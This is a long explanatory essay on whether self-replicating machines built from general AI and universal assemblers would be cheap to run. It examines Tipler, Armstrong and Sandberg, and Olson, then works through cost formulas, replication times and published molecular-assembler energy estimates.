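# Would general AI and universal assemblers be cheap to run once they exist?

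## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself from materials in its surroundings. Living cells do this. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a logical plan for an artificial version in the late 1940s, but no one has yet built one that copies itself from raw materials. Engineers and physicists have since asked what a civilisation could do with such a machine. It might explore or settle the galaxy by launching a spacecraft that copies itself at each star it reaches. It might also grow very rich at home, because each factory would build the next.

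Arguments of this kind depend on two technologies that do not exist. One is general AI, meaning software able to do the full range of mental work that running and repairing the machine requires. The other is a universal assembler, a programmable device that would build almost anything, including itself, by placing molecules or atoms. The arguments usually also rely on the assumption, discussed much less, that neither technology will use much matter, energy or money once somebody has it. This is the cost assumption. Someone could be confident that both technologies will arrive and still reject it, because it concerns what they would use after they are invented.

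### Von Neumann's scheme

A machine that carries a complete plan of itself seems to need a plan that contains the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann escaped the regress by using one set of instructions in two different ways. His machine has four parts:

- a constructor, which reads instructions and builds whatever they describe;
- a copier, which duplicates instructions without interpreting them;
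- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order;
- the instructions, which describe the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not themselves.

To reproduce the machine, the controller first starts the constructor, which follows the instructions to build a second constructor, copier and controller. It then starts the copier, which duplicates the instructions. Last, it puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches that machine on. The new machine has everything its parent had, and the instructions never had to contain a description of themselves because the copier duplicated them directly. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and separately copy for the daughter cell. If someone adds the description of a telescope to the instructions, the machine makes a telescope as well as a copy of itself. This extra ability is a large part of why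 the idea later attracted writers on space travel.

Von Neumann's scheme proves that self-replication involves no contradiction, but it leaves out most of the work. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, noted that the automaton needs a stockroom holding every component that goes into it, and granted that one might call the result a general-purpose assembly robot that happens to build itself. An asteroid has no stockroom, so a machine there would have to turn rock into motors, bearings and circuits, which a constructor that only joins finished parts cannot do. The controller runs two devices in a fixed order, without thinking. That is enough when every part is where the instructions specify, but not when a drill jams or the ore runs out.

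Engineers who have tried to design a spacecraft based on the scheme identify these same two gaps. Hein and Baxter's *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) notes that theorists have formally proved that a self-replicating machine can exist, but that a practically useful one would need considerable computing power and highly sophisticated manufacturing. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), a design study, reports that earlier reviews had identified low computing power and immature AI as the main difficulty. Those assessments predate today's AI models, and software has since advanced much faster than manufacturing. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) still treats AI as necessary for such a probe to function.

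On the manufacturing side, the usual measure is closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a machine can supply. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), NASA's classic 1980 study assumed closure of roughly 90 to 96 per cent, with the rest supplied by "vitamins", parts shipped from home. The missing few per cent are the hardest items to make, including semiconductors and precision bearings. A factory on the Moon could rely on such shipments, but a probe at another star would have to wait decades or centuries for a delivery.

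*More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-replicators, recounts that the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed in 1967 to describe any replicator together with its *Rahmen* (frame), the outside facilities that supply it with energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. The simpler the frame, the more the machine deserves the prefix "self". Zuse hoped to shrink the frame by standardising parts, but he was content to leave the control system outside the machine. He began building an automatic assembler and abandoned it unfinished in 1974.

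### Constructor, assembler and factory

Writers often use "universal assembler" and "universal constructor" interchangeably. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, for example, credits von Neumann with studying "universal assemblers", but he described the more general universal constructor. Ellery's *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* defines this as a machine that can make any physical product, given a suitable program, raw materials and form of energy. Since the machine is itself a physical product, it can make itself. The definition doesn't specify size or method. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* pursues a constructor made from 3D-printed electric motors and control electronics, on the reasoning that anyone who can print those can build any robotic machine. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, a collection of quotations, the physicist Frank Tipler counted a human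 being as a universal constructor specialised for the surface of the Earth.

A universal assembler is one proposed kind of universal constructor. It would build from the bottom up, holding reactive molecules in place so that they bond where the program requires. It matters here because it could eliminate vitamins, the parts a self-copying machine cannot make for itself. If a device can arrange atoms in any pattern, these last few per cent, including computer chips, should be no harder to make than the rest. Whether chemistry allows such a general device is a separate question.

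An ordinary automated factory is neither of these, because it makes a fixed range of products with tools and components from other factories. Even a plant where robots assemble robots gets its chips and bearings from outside suppliers. A constructor needs only a new program to make a new product, and it can make a complete copy of itself.

The early arguments about probes did not depend on molecular assembly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey of the field by Freitas and Merkle, describes Freitas's 1980 design as the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating probe, and adds that it ignored nanotechnology. So a person may doubt universal assemblers and still believe in self-replicating probes, though those probes would be very large.

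### Tipler's argument from cost

The idea of a spacecraft that reproduces goes back to the physicist J. D. Bernal in 1929, and the computer scientist Michael Arbib took it up in 1974. According to *More Recent Developments*, Arbib pictured machines that copy themselves each time they have travelled a set distance, so that they never thin out as they spread in an expanding sphere. In 1980, Tipler used the idea to make an argument about money.

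Tipler's argument responded to a familiar objection from the astronomer Frank Drake, who held that colonising other stars is an outrageously uneconomical way to gain living space, since habitats in the home system would provide it for far less. Drake was thinking of human colonists. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, pointed out that Tipler replaced human-like colonists with machines, which removed the expense of keeping colonists alive.

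Tipler argued that an intelligent species will eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor. Once one reaches another solar system, in his view, its owners can use all of that system's resources, including for projects that would otherwise cost too much. The machine can't really become obsolete either, because its owners can radio it the plans for newer devices. The owners therefore pay for the first machines, and the target systems supply the resources for the others. In a passage that Quotewise also reproduces, Tipler assumed a constructor of roughly human intelligence and the rockets of his own day, and concluded that a species could explore or colonise the galaxy in under 300 million years, for an initial investment smaller than the cost of running a 10-megawatt microwave beacon for several hundred years.

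If the beacon in that comparison draws 10 megawatts and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the power bill comes to about $9 million a year, or some $2.6 billion over three centuries. That is within the range of a single large space mission today. A figure this low cannot include the cost of developing human-level AI and a machine able to build anything. Tipler left that cost out because he expected others to have paid it already. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) reports his point that there are motives other than star travel for developing these technologies.

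Barlow's version assumes a propulsion system that reaches one per cent of the speed of light and an AI system that can build a complete copy of itself from the resources of most star systems. The replicator consists of robots that explore and gather material, a "slow assembler" that refines the material into components, and a large factory that the slow assembler puts together on arrival. With its fuel, one such probe has a mass of about ten million tonnes, but Barlow still calls the initial cost relatively low. The home system launches between ten and a hundred probes and eventually gets data on some 400 billion stars, so at the upper figure it launches one probe per four billion stars. Slow copying also delays the expansion only slightly. If each new factory needs a thousand years before it sends out probes of its own, and the longest hop is 100 light years, the frontier still advances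 at ten elevenths of the probes' speed.

Barlow has a second reason for calling ten million tonnes cheap. He expects self-replicating machines to open up the solar system first and bring about an "age of plenty", after which some idealistic group might pay for the probes. The price is low relative to the income of a society that the same machines have already made rich. That may be right, but it presupposes that the machines are cheap to run, so the probe's affordability is not independent evidence that they are.

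How much money replication saves also depends on the size of the job. Freitas's *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, also from 1980, found that self-reproducing probes become the method of choice for programmes lasting more than ten thousand years and searching more than a million stars. They already beat one-shot probes in searches of more than a thousand stars and at distances beyond 100 light years. Below that scale the advantage is in doubt, as one would expect if a probe that can reproduce costs much more than one that cannot.

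Later authors have mostly repeated the conclusion without re-examining the cost. One conference abstract, *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, calls self-replication the most economical way to explore the galaxy, with minimal investment. Carl Shulman, writing on Reflective Disequilibrium (2018), notes that a first probe could use the energy of its destination star to send out further probes without drawing directly on the Solar System's resources. The probes would still consume whatever matter and energy their design demands, but the sender would not have to supply it. Even Tipler's best-known critics, Carl Sagan and William Newman, objected on grounds other than cost. According to Centauri Dreams, they argued that such probes would spread unchecked and endanger their makers, so a sensible civilisation would not build them.

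### Armstrong and Sandberg's small payload

The most influential modern treatment is *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Armstrong and Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They set out to show that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also send probes to every galaxy within reach, using resources that are small on an astronomical scale. Their method is exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics would allow a future technology to do before anyone can build it. They acknowledge that checking a design against physics is the easy part, and that estimating when, how or whether anyone could build it is much subtler.

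They make two assumptions to argue that what is possible is also plausible. The first is that, over the long term, humans will be able to do anything that nature does. The second is that humans can automate any task they can perform. From the first, they conclude that humans will have self-replicators and AI within a few millennia. They define both broadly, so reprogrammed cells or modified animal brains would qualify. From the second, they conclude that the size of a task is not an obstacle. With enough time, energy and equipment to build more equipment, humans could eventually take apart even a planet.

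They then separate the replicator, the part that copies itself, from the probe, which also includes the rockets. The cost assumption concerns the replicator's mass, because every gram needs fuel to slow it down at the far end. The paper's model replicator has a mass of 30 grams, including the AI and manipulator arms, against an upper limit of 500 tons taken from Freitas. They base the small figure on biology. A robust bacterium weighs less than a trillionth of a gram, and the smallest acorn, at about a gram, is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making acorns.

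Armstrong and Sandberg base their argument about the AI on data storage. DNA holds about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, and the estimate they cite for all the data in the human world was 2.4 × 10²¹ bits, which would fit into less than three grams. They infer that the AI's data and the blueprints would need little more than a few grams. This is reasonable as an estimate of storage, but it doesn't cover the processors, power and cooling the AI needs in order to think, and those requirements may be very different.

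The step from the first assumption to the 30-gram replicator is also larger than it looks. If nature does something, humans might be able to do it too, perhaps even at a similar cost, but this reasoning applies only to the specific things nature does. Acorns make only oaks, and they need soil and help from microbes to do it. The nearest natural example of both ingredients in one body is the one Tipler chose, a human being, who weighs tens of kilograms and could not make a computer chip from ore without other people's help.

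Five years later, Armstrong (2018) presented the same two assumptions to a general audience in *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe* and named energy, material and time as the real limits. The example was a project to dismantle Mercury for solar collectors, which would power the mining that makes more collectors. Armstrong called closing this loop the main assumption. Once it closes, growth is exponential, even if the loop is inefficient. This is a weaker requirement than being cheap in the everyday sense, because a wasteful replicator could still spread if it gathered more than it consumed.

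### The nearest thing to an explicit statement

The physicist S. Jay Olson has come closest to stating the assumption. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2014) models civilisations that spread through the universe at a large fraction of the speed of light. The model assumes that the limits of technology allow self-reproducing spacecraft, sustained travel at such speeds over cosmological distances, and an efficient way to convert ordinary matter into radiation. It also assumes that each species reaches those limits almost at once by cosmic standards, through something like an intelligence explosion, in which technology advances faster and faster. On these assumptions, expansion is "cheap" and costs "exactly one probe" with general replication abilities and sufficiently detailed instructions. Olson adds that the model will need heavy modification if fundamental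 limits rule out long-range travel or self-reproduction.

The formula recurs in later papers with small changes. Olson's *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018) says the total cost need not exceed one self-replicating spacecraft. Olson and Ord's *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) says it is just the cost of launching the first one. Both papers measure cost in probes, which is legitimate for their purpose, since a cosmological model depends only on whether expansion happens and how fast. But "one probe" does not specify a price, and the statements would be equally true if the probe cost a thousand dollars or a century of the world's output.

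Olson's *Capturing the cosmos*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, claims that the probes need not be massive or expensive. It argues that "small, cheap and fallible" is good enough, because a few lucky survivors can start the exponential growth. As proof of concept, Olson offers the insects on a car windscreen, which he describes as flying machines that find resources and reproduce. The essay names self-replicating machines and artificial life as the biggest breakthroughs still to come. Insects show that a small body can hold a controller and a means of reproduction, and run both on very little energy. But they eat food that other organisms have made, and they cannot build a radio telescope or a rocket, so they are weak evidence about a machine that must start from rock and make anything.

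None of these statements considers general AI and universal assemblers separately and explains why each would be cheap. Tipler includes human-level intelligence and universal construction in a machine whose price he compares to a beacon's. Armstrong and Sandberg assume both fit in 30 grams, and Olson assumes both fit in "one probe". All three leave the cost assumption implicit, so we have to infer it from their totals.

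A 2014 review shows how little attention the point had received. Nick Beckstead, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, spent 36 hours investigating whether humans will eventually be able to colonise other stars. He interviewed Anders Sandberg, the engineers Geoffrey Landis and Robert Zubrin, and the science fiction writer Charles Stross. Only Stross was pessimistic, mainly about expense, motivation and the number of people an industrial civilisation needs, and even he thought colonisation likely if advanced AI and robotics arrive. Beckstead judged that using machines would remove or ease most of the obstacles that come from human bodies, such as vulnerability to radiation and short lifespans, and would reduce the mission's mass and therefore the energy it needs. But the sources he read rarely discussed advanced AI, and only Sandberg emphasised it in the interviews. Beckstead left for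 later work whether the necessary advances in AI, robotics and molecular manufacturing are likely, and whether they would make colonisation definitely feasible. His list of further questions does not include what the machines would cost to run.

### The premises

Written out, the cost assumption and the conclusion that people draw from it need five premises:

1. A general AI capable of running and repairing a replicator will need little hardware and little energy.
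2. A universal assembler will turn common raw materials into finished products with little energy and waste, and fast enough to be useful.
3. The whole system will be able to make nearly all of its own parts, including the AI's hardware and the assembler, so that the marginal cost of another copy is little more than the cost of raw materials and energy.
4. The remaining machinery, which mines, refines, generates power and (for a probe) crosses space, will not be so expensive that cheap thought and cheap assembly hardly affect the total.
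5. The development cost, together with the cost of the seed (the first replicator, which people must build by ordinary means), will be small beside the gains, or others will already have paid it for reasons of their own.

Tipler, Barlow and Olson make their strongest case for the step from one probe to many, which requires premise 3 and enough raw material at each destination. That step would also hold for an expensive machine, so the claim that the first machine is cheap depends on the other premises.

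## What would "cheap" have to mean?

All five premises are claims that some cost is small, but none includes an amount. Nobody can test such a claim without knowing which cost is meant, what unit it is measured in, and who pays it.

### Kinds of cost, and units

A replicator's makers pay a development cost once, for the research and design behind the first working machine. They also have to build the seed with ordinary tools and carry it to where it will work. The marginal cost is what each further copy takes, and the operating cost is what a finished machine uses while it thinks, repairs itself or makes things for its owner. The cost assumption covers only marginal and operating costs. The costs of development and the seed enter the argument through the fifth premise.

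Those two can differ greatly. Ellery, in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* (2017), budgeted $12–15 million and six years for a prototype. Ellery had earlier estimated that launching a one-tonne seed factory to the Moon would cost $2 billion. The development budget looks low, because the six years have passed and no such machine exists. The seed might be easier to shrink. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* proposes launching ten tonnes and letting the machine grow to a hundred before it copies itself.

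The cost of making a copy can also differ from the cost of running it. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) distinguishes the energy a living cell needs to copy itself, the time copying takes, and the power a dormant cell needs to stay alive. When energy is scarce, many single-celled organisms use about 10 megajoules per kilogram of growth. A machine could match that figure and still be expensive to own if it had to keep a large computer running between copies.

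The choice of unit also matters. Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator has a mass of only 30 grams, but they add a fusion rocket to stop it at its destination from 80 per cent of light speed. With the rocket, the probe has a mass of 15 tonnes and a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules. The world uses about 18 terawatts, the current figure in Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, so launching one probe takes more than a year and a half of humanity's energy use. Time and computation need separate measures, because a machine that uses little energy can still be slow or hard to control. Money is the most convenient unit but the least stable, because machines that make solar panels and copper wire would change the price of both.

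### What an average copy costs

The average cost of a copy is

c = F/N + m·p + E·q + V

Here F is the cost of development plus the seed, and N is the number of copies. Each copy uses a mass m of feedstock at price p and energy E at price q. V is the cost of the vitamins.

Suppose F is a trillion dollars. Each doubling of the population halves the share that one machine has to carry.

| Doublings | Machines | Share of F per machine |
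|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | $977 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | $954,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | $931 |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 91 cents |

After 40 doublings, the machine's cost depends mainly on the other three terms. A hypothetical one-kilogram replicator might need $1 of feedstock, $1 of energy (36 megajoules, or 10 kilowatt-hours at ten cents each), and a $50 chip that it can't make. Each copy would then cost about $53, nearly all of it for the chip. The 40 doublings would also require 1.1 trillion chips, so chip production would have to double as often as the replicators do.

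Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to make a material from what is in the ground. For most materials, this is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum. An assembler working from ordinary rock would be subject to the same limit, but at today's electricity prices that minimum energy would cost only about a dollar per kilogram.

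A low average cost doesn't help whoever has to raise the money at the start. Ellery calculates that the launch cost of the lunar seed falls from $2 million a kilogram to $2 once there are a million copies. This figure covers only the launch and leaves out everything the copies consume. Somebody must also raise the first $2 billion before any copies exist, and Ellery reports failing to attract investors because the work was too far from the market. The number of copies is also limited. Forty doublings of a 100-tonne factory would use up an asteroid about 40 kilometres across, and a government that wanted only a thousand factories from its trillion-dollar programme would pay about a billion dollars for each.

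In *On Engineering Independence*, Sorok uses a simpler formula for the cost of robot labour in space: energy plus feedstock, divided by the replication rate. It has no F and no V, so it applies to a machine that makes all its own parts and whose makers have already recovered their investment. People who make the cost assumption hope to reach that end state, but the formula can't be used to predict whether anyone will.

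Even the longer formula omits the wear on the parent machine. If a machine took K units of energy to build and makes r products a day for T days, each product carries a share K/(rT) of that energy. If the machine lasts decades, the share is negligible. But in an economy growing at a rate λ, the average machine is only 1/λ old, so Binder replaces the share with λK/r, which rises as growth speeds up. Binder's main example is a solar grid stripped down for rapid reproduction, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. If its factories took no energy to build, the grid could produce enough energy to double about once a week. Counting the factories lengthens this to 13 days, and construction and supply delays lengthen it to 16.

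### How long the doublings take

Forty doublings take 40 years for a machine that copies itself once a year, but about 11 hours for one that does so every 1,000 seconds. Smaller machines should generally be faster. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* plots 126 species and nine actual or proposed artificial replicators, and finds that replication time rises roughly as the fourth root of mass, so something 10,000 times lighter copies itself about ten times as fast. A 30-gram replicator on that trend would need about three months per copy, though according to the book, nobody has established whether the biological rule holds for machines. The book also derives a cube-root rule for one kind of molecular factory, in which small units feed parts to larger ones, so a factory of that kind with eight times the mass would take twice as long to copy itself.

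Freitas and Merkle conclude from these times that only microscopic replicators make commercial sense. Large machines might take a month to a year per copy, so a millionfold expansion (20 doublings) would take two to 20 years. During that time investors would have nothing to sell while paying skilled people to operate the machines remotely, and the factory might be obsolete by the end. At 1,000 seconds per copy, the same expansion takes under six hours (the book gives two and a half days, apparently an error).

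Ellery argues the reverse, that exponential growth outruns the discount investors apply to distant income. On discounting alone, Ellery is right. A factory that doubles every year becomes a million factories in 20 years, while a 10 per cent discount rate divides their value by less than seven. Wages and obsolescence are better objections, and so is the price of the product once a million factories are making it. General AI would remove the wages, but it might make obsolescence worse by speeding up the design of replacements.

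Estimated doubling times for a whole automated economy fall towards the slow end of that range of a month to a year. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder uses American data on what each industry buys from the others, and finds that an economy run by robots and AI with today's production methods could double in about a year if it reinvested everything. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* shortens this to between four and eight months by allowing for things like cheaper, short-lived equipment. By comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double, according to *The industrial explosion*.

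Using the same model, *The AI industrial explosion part 2* gives a maximum growth rate of 0.56 a year with robots and computing at a realistic price and factories at normal working hours. If labour were entirely free, the rate would be 0.61, and the doubling time would fall from about 15 months to 14. Binder assumes that an AI worker needs roughly as much computation as a human brain. Under that assumption, machinery limits growth and making AI even cheaper speeds it up very little, but an AI that needed much more computation would change the result.

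### Complexity against speed

Giving a replicator more arms may not make it copy itself faster. Hall shows why with a very simple model in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*. Let s be the number of basic operations needed to build the machine, n the number of working units in it, and a the operations each unit performs per second. The time to make a copy is g = s/(n·a), and one machine becomes 2^(t/g) machines after a time t. A second arm doubles n, but if it also doubles the size of the machine, it doubles s and g stays the same. Specialised units do shorten the copying time, because a tool that makes only one kind of part can be simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm.

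Hall compares two hypothetical molecular machines. The simple one is a single robot arm of 10 million atoms that follows instructions broadcast from outside. It needs 10,000 steps to place each atom and takes a million steps a second, so it copies itself in 28 hours. The complex one has 2 trillion atoms, contains about 100 miniature assembly lines, and copies itself in two milliseconds. Hall sets the threshold for useful output at 10²⁰ atoms placed per second. The simple machine reaches that rate after 60 doublings, which take 69 days, and the complex one after 17 doublings, which take 34 milliseconds.

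No one has built these machines, and the estimated gap in speed between them depends heavily on the design assumptions. When Freitas and Merkle repeated the comparison, they slowed the conveyors from 10 metres a second to 5 millimetres a second and let the arms place an atom in two motions. For systems of equal mass, the specialised one then copied itself 40 times faster, compared with 50 million times in Hall's analysis. It reached the threshold in 28 seconds, while the arms took 21 minutes. They add that Drexler, whose designs both analyses use, thought the two types might be about equally fast under some conditions. The specialised factory also loses nearly all its freedom to make different parts. Being universal therefore probably makes an assembler slower, but nobody knows by how much.

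An owner can avoid some of the trade-off by starting with the simple machine. One arm working alone would need over 600 years to build the complex factory. If it copies itself first, the total time in generations is k + S/(s·2ᵏ), where k is the number of doublings, s is the size of one replicator and S is the size of the job. This is shortest when the combined size of the replicators reaches 69 per cent of S (the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69). For Hall's machines that means 17 doublings, after which 131,072 arms build the factory together, and the whole job takes 21 and a half days. Evolution can't do this because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, it can't accept a large short-term disadvantage in order to grow faster later.

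This helps keep down the cost of the seed, which can be small and slow, but it helps less with development. Hall extends the idea to a long series of designs, each 5.8 times more complex than the last and twice as fast, and finds that the owner could build the entire series in about a week and a half. But the designs would all have to be ready almost at once, so the time needed to design them would limit the pace of development.

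Hall's broadcast instructions also let many machines share the cost of computation. An arm needs 10¹¹ instructions to copy itself, or 10,000 per atom, but a million arms doing identical work can all receive the same broadcast. The computation then behaves like F, and the amount per copy shrinks as the number of arms grows. This stops working when machines run into different problems, such as a jammed drill or an odd lump of ore, and each needs its own computation.

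### Cheap for whom?

Three thresholds cover most of what people mean by "cheap":

- A household can afford a machine that costs about as much as a car and runs on a few kilowatts.
- A large present-day state can afford a programme of up to about a trillion dollars, spread over a decade or two, and several gigawatts of power.
- A civilisation that commands a star's output has 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times what humanity uses now.

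The money and power limits for the first two are rough, and the income a machine earns can shift them. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000, which is too much for most households, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a capable one would pay for itself in under six months, so plenty of people would borrow to buy one.

A replicator whose AI draws a gigawatt would use nearly $900 million of electricity a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, so no household could run it. A state could run several, and the star's owners could run almost 4 × 10¹⁷. Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probe fails the second threshold as well as the first, since its kinetic energy alone would cost about $25 trillion at the same price. Including the losses they allow for in collecting the sunlight and launching the probe, a launch takes as much energy as the Sun emits in about 14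 millionths of a second.

At that level, the number of machines matters more than the energy each one needs. A probe carrying the 500-ton replicator would use about four minutes of the Sun's output. Sending 1.5 billion of them, two for every galaxy within reach, would take 11,400 years of that output, compared with six hours for the 30-gram version. Armstrong and Sandberg describe even the longer time as insignificant on a cosmic scale, which is fair if the launches aren't urgent.

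Nobody starts with a star's output, though. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury, the first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, which would receive about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and deliver about 3. A tenth of the energy goes into throwing material into space, each batch takes five years to become new collectors, and the planet is gone in 31 years. They think a major government could set up a small mining operation of this kind today, at great expense, and their plan is a fully automated version of it. The seed therefore has to pass the second threshold, because if no state can afford it, the star's output will never become available.

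## What do the designs for molecular assemblers say they would use?

The case that a universal assembler would be cheap to run comes mostly from designs that the engineer Eric Drexler and a few others published between 1992 and 2006. Nobody has built these machines, so every figure for their mass, speed, energy use or price is a calculation. Most of the calculations assume chemical steps that no one has yet carried out in the required sequence.

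Drexler told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that the technology he now calls atomically precise manufacturing does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, notes that the term occurs in one section heading of Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* and nowhere in his technical work. The detailed designs are mainly for machines that make diamondoid, a family of stiff, carbon-rich solids bonded much like diamond. The low cost estimates apply to these materials and may not carry over to a machine that can build almost anything.

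### Drexler's desktop factory

*Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992) includes a worked example of a factory that would fit on a desk. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises the design as a machine of about one kilogram that makes a one-kilogram object, some 20 centimetres across, every hour. It takes in a solution of small organic molecules, which a sorting mechanism picks out and orients. Molecular mills, which are systems of belts and rollers, then press the molecules together, with each station making the same bond repeatedly. The mills produce blocks up to a micrometre wide, and robot arms join these into bigger blocks, with larger and slower arms at each stage. There are ten stages in all. If the factory can make all its own parts, it can copy itself in about an hour.

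The factory would produce more power than it uses. Its feedstock contains more hydrogen than the product needs, and combining the spare hydrogen with oxygen releases heat and forms water. According to Freitas, who reports Drexler's figures, this releases 17 megajoules per kilogram of product. About 1.7 megajoules can't do useful work, because the atoms end up in a more ordered arrangement. Driving the mills, sorters and computers takes another 3, which leaves a surplus of about 12. At a kilogram an hour, the factory would deliver 3.3 kilowatts of power and give off about 1.3 kilowatts of waste heat, less than an electric kettle.

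The surplus energy comes from the feedstock, a fuel that the factory partly burns. Freitas also expects that joining small diamondoid parts into larger structures will probably take around 13 megajoules per kilogram, which would use up the surplus. The balance holds only where somebody supplies hydrocarbons and oxygen. A machine that had to get its carbon from carbon dioxide would first have to put back the 33 megajoules per kilogram that carbon releases when it burns. That is only about a dollar's worth of electricity, but the energy budget for a replicator away from Earth should include it.

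*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites *Nanosystems* for the view that materials would dominate the basic cost of production, and puts them at 10 to 50 cents per kilogram, excluding development, distribution and legal compliance. *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, also gives "tens of cents per kilogram". The institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* adds that designing the product may be the largest cost, which is one reason the institute has followed AI so closely.

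### Why small machines might be cheap

Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* lists the costs that recur with every unit a factory makes: labour, energy, raw materials, equipment, sites, insurance and waste disposal. Supporters of molecular manufacturing think it would reduce nearly all of them.

An arm of length L whose tip moves at speed v can make about v/L strokes a second. If the parts it handles have a mass proportional to its own, the time it needs to process its own mass is proportional to L/v. A metre-long arm that makes one stroke a second would make a million a second if it were shrunk to a micrometre and its tip moved at the same speed. Each stroke would move far less material, but a kilogram of machinery would contain far more arms. In a 2003 debate quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler said that shrinking moving parts a millionfold multiplies a factory's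 productivity per unit mass by the same factor.

According to Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, the robot arm in *Nanosystems* contains about 4 million atoms, and Drexler's target is more than a million operations a second. If each operation added one atom, the arm would place as many atoms as it contains in about four seconds. But Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculated that a device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram. To make anything large, the machines would have to copy themselves first, as with Hall's single arm.

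If an assembler makes enough goods over its lifetime, its purchase price adds little to the cost of each one. *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006) describes a hypothetical household machine that weighs 10 kilograms, costs $4,400, makes a kilogram of goods an hour, runs half the time and lasts ten years. It would make about 44,000 kilograms of goods, so the purchase would add only ten cents per kilogram, or a dollar if the machine cost ten times as much. But if the $4,400 machine wore out after a month, it would have made only 365 kilograms, and the purchase would add about $12 per kilogram.

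The feedstock is cheap because diamondoid is nearly all carbon and hydrogen. Phoenix expected the machinery to need only micrograms of metal catalyst per kilogram. Other elements cost more. Freitas priced silicon at $110 a kilogram, phosphorus at $354 and germanium at $1,150, in the forms a factory might use. Trace amounts hardly affect the total cost, but these prices would matter for a product made largely of such elements.

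The designs need no labour because the work never varies. Phoenix deliberately avoided sensors and feedback, and relied on broadcast instructions, as Hall did. A trillion-byte file could describe the whole factory, and sending it to every part of the machine would use about 0.6 kilowatt-hours. Such a factory needs no general AI to run it, as long as clean feedstock arrives through a pipe.

A part moving through gas or fluid loses more energy over a fixed distance when it moves faster, because drag increases with speed. Phoenix notes that the control system could save as much energy as the owner liked by using more rods and moving them more slowly. The owner would then need more machinery for the same output, which is affordable if the machinery is as cheap as the designs suggest.

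### How far the estimates differ

Phoenix wanted a factory that ordinary engineers could design as soon as a working fabricator existed, meaning a microscopic device that assembles molecules under computer control. The factory would be about a metre wide and weigh 9.4 kilograms. Each fabricator would build a cube 200 nanometres across, roughly its own size. Machinery would then join eight cubes into one twice as wide, and repeat this for 19 steps, until 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of the original cubes formed a four-kilogram block. The process would take about three hours, a figure Phoenix called "plausible, though not defensible".

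The Merkle-Freitas assembler, designed between 2000 and 2003, is much smaller and simpler. It is a single device of about 200 million carbon atoms that floats in liquid n-octane. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains how it pulls in dissolved acetylene for its carbon, gets rid of surplus hydrogen by making more octane, and slowly pushes out the finished object. Sound waves in the liquid provide its power and instructions.

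| Design | Mass | Time to make its own mass | Energy needed per kg | Waste heat | Estimated cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's desktop factory | 1 kg | 1 hour | None (12 MJ surplus) | 1.3 kW | 10–50 cents |
| Freitas's personal nanofactory | 10 kg | 10 hours | No separate figure | No figure | $1 |
| Phoenix's nanofactory | 9.4 kg | 9–12 hours, for a full copy | 500 MJ, or up to 900 MJ with cooling | 200 kW | Under $20 for energy, feedstock not estimated |
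| Merkle-Freitas assembler | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg | 12 days | 3.8 million MJ | 14–57 trillionths of a watt | $100,000 for energy |

Most of the spread comes from how much energy each design loses per atom. A bond between two carbon atoms holds about 556 zeptojoules (zJ), where 1 zJ is 10⁻²¹ joules. A kilogram of diamond contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so Drexler's 3 megajoules come to 60 zJ per atom. A process that lost one bond's energy per atom would dissipate 28 megajoules per kilogram, which would eliminate the surplus. Drexler's figure therefore requires the machinery to recover most of the energy of each reaction, as a spring returns the work of compressing it. Freitas says that Drexler thought losses might in theory fall to 1 zJ per atom, but gave about 1,000 zJ for methods not designed to save energy. Freitas also cites the computer scientist Ralph Merkle as saying that essentially all current proposals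 lose a lot of energy.

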